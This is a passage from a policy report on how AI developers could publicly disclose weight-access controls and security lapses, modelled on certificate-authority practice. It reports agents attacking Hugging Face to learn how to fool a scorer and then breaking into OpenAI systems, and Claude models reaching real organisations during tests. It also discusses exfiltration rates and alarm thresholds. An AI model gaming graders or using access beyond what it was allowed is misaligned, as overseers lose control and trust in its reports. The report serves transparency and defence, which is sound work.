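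This is a dated public record of a change in who could access particular weights, and it gives an attacker almost no useful information. It also shows that OpenAI took six days after the lockdown to find the last checkpoint, which suggests that it did not have a complete list of where these models were running. On 28 July, the day before it found that checkpoint, OpenAI had told the public that the model was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers.

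On 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI said the incident had no impact on customer data, product functionality or availability. That statement does not mention weights, so readers cannot tell from it whether the agents could have reached any from that cluster.

### The review by METR and Redwood

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine part of the incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

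OpenAI first stated that the agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues corrected this, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August summary also describes many agents continuing the attack because of what they believed about the scorer.

The review had a narrow scope, however. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the following:

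- the earlier incidents during training
- the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure
- OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs

The second item is the closest to weight security. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they did not vouch for it. CCADB recommends that a CA's auditor compare the CA's public reports with the evidence, and the researchers' review was not designed to do that. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public learns about that work only through OpenAI.

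OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. It also commented on the text, and the researchers adjusted emphasis and tone in response. They were open about this and stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a better safeguard than a redaction mark alone, because someone who has seen the removed text has judged whether it matters.

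METR has since called for AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

### Anthropic's disclosures

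Anthropic began to review its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

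A CA would have had to publish a preliminary report by 27 July, so Anthropic was about three days late by that standard. Still, this was the only one of the four cases in which the developer broke the news itself. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure deserves some of the credit for Anthropic's discovery, because Anthropic says it prompted the search. CCADB asks CAs to look for related incidents at other CAs because one organisation's report can help another find its own problems.

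Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments, had left a connection open. Anthropic therefore thought that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

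In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic's correction does most of what CCADB asks of a CA that has understated an incident. The company explains that it had relied on an automated AI search to disclose quickly, and that it found the missed transcripts while collecting material for METR. The assessment's introduction gives only the month of that discovery, August, whereas a CA would have given the day.

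The September assessment also contains the closest equivalent in these disclosures to CCADB's "Where we got lucky" field. In July, Anthropic had described its newest model's decision to stop the attack after identifying the target as real as encouraging. It later re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, and in most runs the model continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome might have been luck. Anyone who read only the July account would have had too much confidence in the model.

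#### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic stated on 31 August that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because they took place in another company's test environment. That is plausible, but CCADB warns CAs against giving this kind of assurance when nobody outside can corroborate it. In the same post, Anthropic describes a security effort, begun in April, that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It does not give the number of accounts before or after the reduction.

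In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions he had sent it in August. He had asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A fourth incident was soon disclosed.

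Casar had no power to remove Anthropic from anything comparable to a root store. A CA that left such questions unanswered on Bugzilla for more than seven days would breach the reporting rules, no matter who had asked them.

Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation by METR on better terms than those for OpenAI's review. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and they can extend it. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the run that worried it most.

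Developers disclose some lapses only within a longer report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The lapse affected safeguards against misuse, not weight security. It lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the public learned of it about four months after it ended. Most press coverage of the risk report led with something else. CAs must file separate incident reports, which are much harder to overlook.

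### What the law requires developers to report

Almost everything above was voluntary. Several laws now require developers to report some incidents, but most of the reports go to officials in confidence.

| Rule | Does a theft of weights count? | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An annual summary, anonymised and aggregated |
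| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably the same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably only general annual reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days from becoming aware | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by right |
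| US securities rule | If it matters to investors in a listed company | Four business days from deciding that it is material | The Securities and Exchange Commission | The whole filing |

#### California and New York

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". If a spy agency copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading. It might have to later, if somebody used the copy to injure people and the developer could trace the injury to it, but by then the warning would be of little use.

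The other three kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The last does not require an injury, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, because the test was meant to elicit hacking but not an escape from the test, though it is open to dispute which of these matters.

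The public could not easily find out whether OpenAI reported it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the annual summaries leave out names. Large developers that fail to report can face the same penalties as for other violations of the law that requires the reports. Members of the public can also submit reports to the Office of Emergency Services, though they can seldom learn of a theft.

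The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition, which would have covered a theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53 and probably added the requirement of injury. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's and matches CCADB's, but a developer only has to tell the state, whereas a CA must report publicly.

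#### The European Union

The EU's rules come closest to treating stolen weights as a CA would treat a stolen key. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights, even by the model itself. Developers that signed the safety and security chapter must send a first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

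The contents also resemble those of a CA's report, since the developer has to give the dates, the chain of events, a root cause analysis and its response. The main difference is that officials at the AI Office can read the reports but researchers, customers and rival developers cannot, so none of them can point out that a company made the same promise after its last incident. Meta did not sign, so it is not bound by the Code's timetable, although the Act's general duty to report serious incidents still applies to it.

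#### Listed companies

Only the US securities rule reliably produces a public report. A listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, the company has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect in a public filing. The company can delay the filing if the US attorney general determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. This exception might well apply if a foreign state stole a model's weights.

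The rule applies to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to Meta, but not to a privately held developer. Its test is whether an incident matters to investors, so a theft that endangers the public might not require disclosure if it made little difference to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. The rule's treatment of sensitive detail is more useful. A company must report the incident but can omit technical details about its systems or planned response that would impede the repair.

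## How much could a developer publish about weight access without helping a thief?

A developer could publish most of what outsiders need to judge who can reach its weights, including which controls exist, roughly how many people and programs have access, how often somebody reviews the access list, and which attackers the developer doesn't expect to stop. The developer should withhold product names, network details, alarm settings and the location of any unfixed weakness. Drafting the document is the easiest way to see what to publish and what to withhold.

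### A draft weight-access practice statement

The draft below was written for this report and is modelled on a certificate authority's certification practice statement (CPS). The company and all its numbers are imaginary.

A developer's disclosure about weight access could take many of its topics from the parts of a certification practice statement (CPS) that deal with protecting keys, such as who holds a trusted role, how many people a task requires, how long logs are kept, and where copies are stored. It would also need to cover topics that hardly arise for a CA's root key, such as the speed of outgoing data, the suppliers that run the model, and the many programs that must read the weights.

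The other starting point is RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3, adapted from NIST Special Publication 800-53. That catalogue groups controls into families such as access control, audit and accountability, personnel security, physical protection and supply chain risk management. If a developer used these family names as headings, readers could easily compare its statement with RAND's list and with other developers' statements.

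Publishing a line on each of the 262 controls would be a mistake, because it would show thieves which ones are unfinished. The draft therefore includes only the facts that bear most directly on who can take the weights. In announcing its first study of the subject, RAND (2024) urged developers to prioritise seven measures, including keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access the weights, running programmes against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. RAND judged all seven feasible within a year and found that none was widely used.

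The wording follows Mozilla's advice that CAs describe what the organisation does ("The CA reviews...") and generally avoid "shall". Mozilla also accepts tables in place of prose. In the last column, "overseer" means a body that reads a confidential report, as Mozilla can read a CA's detailed controls report.

| Subject | Draft public sentence | What a reviewer could check | What a thief would gain | Tier |
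|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "This statement covers the weights of every model the company has not released for download, including versions saved during training." | The inventory of weights against the list of models | Nothing | Public |
| Places | "The company keeps complete sets of weights only in its own data centres and those of two suppliers. No laptop or desktop computer holds one." | A sample of staff computers | Which places not to search | Public; sites to overseer |
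| People | "Between 20 and 50 people, including suppliers' staff, have standing access. Up to 200 others may request it, for at most eight hours at a time." | The access list, and who can add names to it | A rough number of people to bribe or deceive | Public as ranges; exact numbers to overseer |
| Copying | "Two people with standing access must approve each copy to a new system. Software refuses a copy with fewer approvals." | An attempted copy with one approval; records of past copies | Little; he would expect such a rule | Public; product to overseer |
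| Review | "A security team reviews every person and program with access at least once every 90 days and removes any that no longer need it." | Dated records of each review | How long an unneeded account might last | Public; dates to overseer |
| Automated accounts | "Between 200 and 400 automated accounts can read weights. No single person can change the software that uses them. AI agents have no standing access." | The list of accounts; an attempted change without a second reviewer | A sense of scale | Public as a range; list to overseer |
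| Suppliers | "Supplier A and Supplier B run the company's models. The company controls the decryption keys and releases them only to approved machines." | Contracts; records of key releases | Two names that customers already know | Public |
| Logs | "The company logs all access to weights and keeps the logs for at least two years. Nobody with standing access can alter them." | A two-year-old entry; an attempted deletion | How long the evidence lasts | Public |
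| Speed of copying | "Copying a complete set of weights out over the network would take at least seven days." | A timed transfer of dummy data | An upper limit on the speed | Public; exact cap to overseer |
| Alarms | "Staff investigate every alarm about outgoing data within one hour." | An alarm that the auditor sets off | His likely head start | Public; threshold to overseer |
| Level claimed | "The company meets RAND's SL2 but not yet SL3. It does not expect to stop state intelligence services or people with standing access." | A map from RAND's controls to the company's | Confirmation that strong attackers have a chance | Public; map to overseer |
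| Known gaps | "Seven of RAND's 262 SL3 controls are unfinished. The company will finish them by 30 June 2027." | The auditor's list, then and a year later | That openings exist, but not where | Number and date public; list to overseer |

Passwords, keys and the weights themselves belong in neither the public statement nor the overseer's report.

The table is an extract, and a full statement would also have headings for buildings, background checks, training and disaster recovery. Where the company had nothing to state under a heading, it would write "No Stipulation", and Mozilla encourages CAs to add a short reason when they do this. The statement would need an index of models. A company like Anthropic, which doesn't give its smaller models the same protection as its larger ones, would have to show which promises apply to which model. Mozilla suggests that a CA with several families of certificates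 make a table matching each family to its practice statement and the scope of its audit.

Some real developers couldn't truthfully make all of these promises. The speaker in *Security*, the FAR.AI talk on the RAND levels, said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still hold weights, and expected developers to reduce this. If such a company wrote that certain older models would remain on researchers' machines until a given date, it would direct a thief to those machines. It would do better to remove the weights from them before publishing.

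### Counting people and programs

A company can easily understate how many people have access by counting only those who can open the weight files today. An administrator who can't open them, but can add herself to the group that can, has access in practice. So does an engineer who can make unreviewed changes to a program that reads the weights. A sound definition would count everyone who can read, copy or change the weights, or give anyone that ability, without another person's approval. Using it might raise a company's count from, say, thirty people to three hundred.

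The draft gives a range for two reasons. People join and leave all the time, so an exact figure would soon be false. Let's Encrypt had trouble with an exact figure when its "90-day" certificates turned out to last a second longer. A range also hides small changes. If the published number fell from 34 to 33 in the month the press reported an engineer's dismissal, a reader could infer that she had held access, and a spy might contact her.

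Developers could agree to report the number of people with authorised access to weights in fixed bands, for instance under 20, 20 to 50, 50 to 100, 100 to 250, and more than 250. A company that could choose its own range might write "between 5 and 500". With fixed bands, readers could compare companies and notice when one moved up a band. The stricter experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study wanted authorised access cut to the low tens, and the lowest bands would show which companies come near that.

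Publishing a range for the share of employees who can access the weights would help someone recruiting an insider a little. The recruiter would know whether one employee in a hundred or one in five had access, but would still have to find out which ones.

Automated accounts need different treatment because their number means little by itself. Every machine that answers customers' questions has to load the weights, so a few hundred accounts may be normal for a popular model. It matters more who can change the software behind those accounts, since any of those people could make a legitimate program send the weights somewhere else. The draft adapts ISRG's rule that nobody who can deploy its certificate software may also change the core code on their own.

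The draft mentions AI agents separately because an agent may work with the permissions of the employee who started it. If that employee has standing access and the agent inherits it, the statement "AI agents have no standing access" would be false even if no agent had its own account. An auditor could test this by having an agent try to open a dummy weight file.

The draft counts suppliers' staff among the people with access, whereas Anthropic's published definitions of an insider leave open whether they include the cloud companies that run Claude. The draft also names the suppliers, because customers who buy a model through a cloud service know whose service it is. A supplier that no customer sees, such as a firm that repairs the storage hardware, is closer to a configuration detail, so the developer could leave it off the public list and still count its staff.

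### The level and the gaps

Nobody certifies a developer's security level. The draft partly avoids this problem by promising the controls on a particular list, which an auditor can count. It should cite the August 2026 edition, because RAND may revise the list, and that would change the company's position even if its defences stayed the same. Mozilla similarly advises CAs to give version numbers for the documents they refer to.

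One weakness of the count is that it treats all controls alike. Seven unfinished controls might all be minor, or one might be the control that stops an administrator copying everything overnight. The auditor could grade the gaps, and the company could publish how many were serious. Any detail beyond that would narrow a thief's search. If the company reported only that it had seven gaps, he would have 262 places to look, but if it added that all seven were in physical protection, he could ignore the network and study the building.

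Readers can hold the company to the deadline. If the next edition still lists seven gaps with a new date, anyone can see that the company missed the old one. Chrome stopped trusting Entrust over a similar record of broken promises.

### How long would copying take?

Outgoing data is the hardest subject in the table, because publishing one figure about it can be harmless while publishing another can disable a defence. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) and a device on the only route out limits traffic to 10 megabits a second.

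- At 10 megabits a second, copying takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.
- At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

Suppose a company caps the rate at which data can leave its servers at 10 megabits a second, and promises that copying out its 8-trillion-bit model would take at least seven days. A thief who knows the model's size can divide it by seven days and learn that the cap is at most about 13 megabits a second. He can't learn the exact cap this way, and knowing it wouldn't let him copy the model any faster. A thief who doesn't know the size can't work out even the upper limit. Publishing a time instead of a speed also means the company doesn't have to publish the model's size, which rivals might want to know.

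The alarm's threshold, however, belongs in the overseer's report. If the alarm sounds when more than 2 megabits a second leave for an unfamiliar destination, a thief who has read that threshold can send 1.9 and finish copying the weights unnoticed in about 49 days. Mozilla seems to accept this sort of omission from CAs, since one of its model sentences describes a CA's security centre continuously monitoring events that affect its issuance systems, without mentioning what triggers a response.

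Readers can tell that the company would have time to act on an alarm without knowing the threshold that sets it off. If a full copy takes at least seven days and staff look at every alarm within an hour, no more than about 0.6% of the weights can leave in that hour. Readers can't judge how often a real theft would fail to set off the alarm, but an overseer who knew the threshold could.

The review interval makes the slowest thefts harder. A thief who stays at 1 megabit a second needs access for 93 days, and the company reviews all access at least every 90 days, so at least one review will fall within the theft. At 1.9 megabits a second, the thief could finish between two reviews, which is another reason to keep the threshold secret. The draft avoids the phrase "every quarter" because a company could hold one review in the first week of January and the next in the last week of June, nearly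 six months apart, and still have held one in each quarter.

#### What the promise has to cover

The seven-day sentence could be true and still mislead readers, partly because the thief's copy may be smaller than the original. Engineers often round the numbers in a model to make it cheaper to run. Rounding from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the size by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality. A thief with enough control of the machines could do the same before sending anything. At 10 megabits a second, the 250-gigabyte version would take 2.3 days to send. To keep its promise for that version, the company would need a cap of about 3.3 megabits a second.

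There may also be several routes out for the weights. If ten sites each hold a copy and each has its own cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief with access to all ten could copy a tenth of the weights from each and finish in about 22 hours. The promise should therefore limit the combined rate across all routes. As the draft says, the promise covers only the network. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a full statement would also need a sentence about removable storage.

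A cap on outgoing data also has to allow for the company's normal business. If a token takes about four bytes, 10 megabits a second is enough for roughly 27 billion tokens of text a day, which would satisfy most services but perhaps not the largest. Images and video need far more. A company that sells a lot of them can't put a 10-megabit cap on everything that leaves its data centres, so it would have to separate the machines that hold weights from the ones that send images and video to customers. Otherwise it would have to promise a shorter time or none.

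### What only the overseer would see

The rule about copying shows what a confidential controls report, like the one Mozilla can request, would add to the public statement.

The developer would tell the public that two people must approve each copy of the weights. The auditor's report to the overseer would name the approval software, give the exact number of people who can approve, and describe the tests. Suppose the company copied weights to new systems 400 times during the year. The auditor first tries to copy a dummy file with one approval, to see whether the software refuses. She then picks 60 of the 400 copies at random and checks whether two different people approved each one.

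If 20 of the 400 copies had lacked a second approval, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them in her sample of 60. She is much less likely to catch a single theft, because a thief needs only one copy and any particular copy has only a 15% chance of being in the sample. An overseer who read the sample size, and not only that the auditor "found no exceptions", would know to ask for a computer check of all 400, which shouldn't be difficult if the approvals are in the log.

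The overseer's report would also include the alarm threshold, the exact cap, the list of unfinished controls and perhaps a summary of tests by hired attackers. It should leave out the full reports of those tests, as is ordinary for CAs, because an overseer of several AI developers would otherwise hold instructions for stealing weights from all of them.

No one yet oversees AI developers the way Mozilla oversees certificate authorities. The EU's AI Office receives confidential security documents from companies that signed its Code of Practice. According to Daily Sabah, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures, though not specifically the protection of weights. A developer could begin now by paying an auditor to write the report and showing it in confidence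 to a government agency or to large customers. But it would then be choosing its own overseer, which is much weaker than having one with the power to punish it.

### The case for saying less

#### State attackers

An intelligence service has the staff to use details that a criminal would ignore. It can study a published statement for a year, plant an employee, and wait. Anthropic openly excludes such services from the attackers it expects to stop, and giving them any help is hard to justify.

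How much a statement would help a thief depends on the method of attack. In one RAND example, finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, a leading state might have a better than 80% chance of success and an amateur less than 20%. Publishing the number of people with access can't add much to the state's odds there. It might matter more for attacks that even a state would find difficult, such as getting two approvers to cooperate. The most helpful facts for that attack are the approvers' names and habits, which the draft leaves out.

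Specialists in defence against states also publish a lot. RAND has released a design for SL5 data centres that strictly separates the systems, connects them with links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. Thiergart and colleagues have published a draft standard for the same level. They evidently think a defence good enough to stop a state will still work after the attacker has read about it.

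That precedent applies only partly, because a practice statement, unlike a general design, shows which parts a particular company has built. Security staff would probably object most to publishing the count of unfinished controls, and they may be right when the attackers are states. A company worried mainly about states could omit the count and publish only the security level it claims and the date by which it expects to reach the next one.

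#### Combining small facts

Twelve sentences that are harmless one at a time may still help a thief who reads them together.

The combination of limits would sometimes discourage a thief. The draft gives eight hours as the limit on temporary access and seven days, or 168 hours, as the minimum time for a full copy. A thief using one engineer's temporary access could therefore copy at most a twenty-first of the weights over the network in one session, and would need 21 sessions, each with its own request and log entry, to copy them all.

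Other combinations of details would help a thief, especially if he compared editions. If the published range for people with access rose from "20 to 50" to "50 to 100" in the same edition that first named Supplier B, he could guess that many of the new people worked there and target them first. The company could make this harder by updating its ranges once a year, on a fixed date, and printing the date beside each one. A statement such as "On 1 January 2027, between 20 and 50 people" stays true even if the number later changes, but readers would have figures up to a year old.

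A company could also test the whole document before publishing it by hiring two teams of comparable skill to plan a theft, giving the draft to only one, and comparing their plans. A single trial would prove little, because teams vary and one may be luckier, but it ought to catch a sentence that reveals something important. RAND's priorities already include this kind of outside testing, so the extra cost would mostly be a second team.

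#### Drawing attention

The first developer to admit that it hasn't reached SL3 would probably get bad headlines and perhaps attract thieves. A state that wants the best model will go after the company that has it, whatever that company has published, but a criminal who would settle for any of several models might well pick the developer whose statement describes the weakest security.

A company that says nothing can still be reported on, as the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic showed. A developer that publishes its own account at least chooses the wording and can point to an auditor.

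If developers published on the same day, to the same outline, none would draw extra attention for going first. About a year's notice would give them time to fix the worst problems they would otherwise have to disclose. Mozilla is doing something similar by giving all CAs until July 2027 to meet its new documentation rules. The developer with the worst practices would still stand out, and that pressure is much of the reason for publishing.

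#### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A company can reverse a decision to withhold a fact, but not a decision to publish it. This matters more for weights than for most secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

This is a good reason to start with a fairly short statement and add to it each year. A first edition might contain the rules, the bands for people and accounts, and the attackers the company doesn't expect to stop. The copying time and the gap count could follow once the overseer has checked them. That reason doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because public pressure can only protect weights before somebody steals them.

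### Could signed records replace some of the prose?

The draft promises that the company releases decryption keys only to approved machines. Software could enforce that promise and keep a record of it. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, released by OPAQUE, a company that specialises in confidential computing (hardware that isolates a program so that even the operator of the machine can't inspect it). A developer encrypts its weights before they leave its servers and signs the conditions under which another organisation's machine may unlock them. The check then runs as follows:

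1. The program that is going to run the model asks a "key broker" for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the conditions require it, produce evidence that ties the challenge to the software actually running and to a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures on the evidence, the chain of certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
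4. If everything matches, the broker seals the decryption key so that only that program can use it. If anything doesn't match, it releases no key.

The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. That stops a machine from getting the key again, but it doesn't affect a copy of the weights that someone has already decrypted and taken.

The procedure has the same weakness as a browser's check of a bank's certificate. The broker trusts a signature because of the key that made it, and it can't detect whether an attacker has extracted that key from the hardware. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on these chips are documented, and that OPAQUE refers to the research on them without claiming to have solved the problem.

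Signed conditions would be a clear improvement for the sentence about suppliers. An auditor could read exactly which hardware and software the company had approved, and compare the conditions with the broker's records of released keys. The conditions shouldn't be public, since they list configuration details. Each time it signed a new version, the company could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. An overseer with the full document could confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and the public could see how often the conditions had changed.

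The developer would still have to write most of the other sentences in prose and have an auditor check them. The standard deals with weights that have left the developer's servers. As Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, put it, "WCM protects the model from the customer." It isn't designed to stop the developer's own engineers, who may reach the weights before encryption, and its records don't show how many people can do so. It also gives new power to whoever can sign the conditions, since that person could approve a thief's machine. The company would need to require two people to sign them, and would have to state that rule in prose.

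The standard is also new. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker because it runs the broker and the program together in one ordinary process on made-up evidence. The public test suite's 91 cases check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. A developer that reported "91 out of 91" in its practice statement would show that the code works as written, but would provide no evidence about the machines its suppliers use.

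Even a well-run system of this kind may not stop state attackers. *AI Security Priorities* argues for stronger, purpose-built hardware protection of weights, partly because trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a chip that confidential computing usually relies on, are insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings. A developer could cite signed records as evidence that its suppliers follow the agreed conditions, but it should still say which attackers it doesn't expect those conditions to stop.

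## How could a developer report a weight-security lapse in public?

A developer that publishes a practice statement about its weights will sooner or later break one of its promises. It could then report the lapse on the same two tracks that certificate authorities (CAs) use. It would begin a public report within 72 hours for any broken promise, and also send a confidential notice within 24 hours if somebody may have reached the weights or could still do so. Most of the CAs' incident-report template fits weights after small changes. Finding someone who could receive the confidential notice and punish a developer that keeps failing is harder.

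### Which lapses would count

Most AI rules require a report only after harm occurs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that most policy-oriented ones, including the EU AI Act's, leave out near misses. The final version of New York's RAISE Act covers theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

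The EU's Code of Practice is broader. Its glossary, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines exfiltration as an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accessing or transferring weights from secure storage. Opening a weight file without permission would meet that definition even if the person copied nothing. If an account could have opened the file but didn't, that would be a "near miss", which developers need to mention only when it bears on a serious incident they are already reporting.

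A duty to report every failure to keep a published security commitment would also cover near misses. The company wouldn't have to determine whether anyone was harmed. It would only have to determine whether it kept its commitments, which it can usually do within 72 hours.

### The template, adapted

The table adapts the main fields in CCADB's template, plus one from Mozilla's confidential form. The overseer is whoever receives the confidential version.

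| Field in a CA's report | Counterpart for weights | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When the lapse began, when the CA noticed, when it ended | The same three dates for the improper access | Public |
| Policies broken | Section and edition of the practice statement | Public |
| Source of the disclosure | Company, auditor, supplier or outsider | Public |
| Total certificates affected | Models exposed, and complete copies of each | Models public; copies as a range; locations to overseer |
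| Certificates still valid | Copies still exposed, and copies known to have left | Public |
| Types of certificate | Released, unreleased or retired models | Public; names of unreleased models to overseer |
| A way for outsiders to find every affected certificate | What the logs record and what they would miss | Summary public; blind spots to overseer until fixed |
| Was issuance stopped, and why or why not? | Was access suspended, for whom, and why or why not? | Public |
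| List of affected certificates | Access records for the period | Overseer |
| Recommended action for root programs | Whom the overseer should warn | Overseer |

A public report should say when the lapse happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer disclosed it. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July and that Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, 83 days later. Readers can't tell from those two dates whether Anthropic was slow to notice or slow to publish.

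Two of the fields fit weights less neatly. The number of certificates still valid falls to zero as a CA revokes them, but the number of copies of the weights known to have left the developer can never fall. A CA can also stop issuing certificates for a day while the existing ones keep working. A developer that suspended all access to its weights would shut down its own chatbot, because the machines that answer customers have to read them. The developer should therefore report separately whether it has suspended access for staff, suppliers and automated accounts.

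### An invented lapse

This invented incident concerns the imaginary company whose draft practice statement promised to review all access to weights at least every 90 days. In spring 2027, a contractor's read access stays active for 40 days after her contract ends.

Under this draft, the company might have nothing to report, because someone who left the day after a review could keep her access for 89 days without the company breaking its promise. The statement needs another sentence, such as "The company removes a person's access within 24 hours of the end of her job or contract." Suppose the company had added that sentence.

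The company discovers the account at 09:10 UTC on 10 May. Its confidential notice is due by 09:10 on 11 May, and the core of it might read:

> On 10 May a scheduled review found that a former contractor's account could still read model weights. She worked for Firm C, which maintains the company's storage hardware, and her contract ended on 31 March. The company closed the account at 09:25 and suspended Firm C's other accounts for a day while it checked them. The account, maint-07, could read two complete copies of the public model and one of a model due for release in July, all in hall 4 of the Ohio site. It logged in once, on 2 April from 14:02 to 14:13, from the contractor's usual internet address. The storage system logs every opening of a weight file, and the log shows none by this account. Firm C emails the names of staff who leave to a mailbox, but the employee who read it changed jobs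 on 22 March and nobody took over. Four other suppliers use the same mailbox, and staff are still checking those suppliers' accounts. The company asks the overseer to warn other developers that use Firm C.

A preliminary public report is due by 13 May. It need only state that a former contractor's account kept read access to weights in breach of the 24-hour rule, that the company has closed the account, and that the logs show no copying. The full report follows by 27 May:

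> From 31 March to 10 May 2027 a former contractor could read the weights of two models, one of them unreleased. This broke section 5.3 of the company's practice statement, edition 1. A scheduled review found the account, and the company closed it within 15 minutes. The account could reach between one and five complete copies. It logged in once, for 11 minutes. The storage system logs every opening of a weight file and recorded none by this account. The company suspended this supplier's staff for a day while it checked their accounts. It did not suspend its own staff, whose accounts close by a different process. The supplier had reported the contractor's departure to a mailbox that nobody was reading. Four other suppliers used the same mailbox, and the company checked all their accounts and found no others that should have been closed. Staff now repeat this check every morning. From 30 June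 software will close each account when the contract ends, and by 31 July the auditor will test it with a dummy account. The company was lucky that the former contractor did not open the weights, because no alarm would have alerted staff. The company will add one by 30 June.

The company removed the account name, the hall and the site because they would help a thief and be of almost no use to an honest reader. It removed the supplier's name because a thief could approach the supplier's other staff, or look for the same mistake at its other clients. The overseer can give the name to those clients, who need it. The exact login times and the internet address might identify a woman nobody has accused of anything.

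The company left out the July release date because it is a commercial secret, and it should say so if anyone asks. The preliminary report left out the mailbox shared by four other suppliers because it was still an open weakness on 13 May. By 27 May the company had checked every account that depended on the mailbox, and leaving it out then would have made the problem look smaller than it was.

The company writes "the log shows none" because CCADB tells CAs not to make claims that nobody can corroborate, and "no weights were stolen" would be one. Readers can partly test the company's account against its practice statement. A full copy takes at least seven days to send over the network, so she could have sent at most about 0.1% of the weights in an 11-minute session. But if she had left a program running, 40 days would have been more than enough to send a full copy. The company would therefore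 have to show the overseer its outgoing traffic for the whole period and proof that she could not have altered the logs.

### When to publish

A CA must publish once it has mitigated the risk, which can happen long before a full repair. The invented company could publish in May because the morning check had already mitigated the risk, although its new software wasn't due until 30 June.

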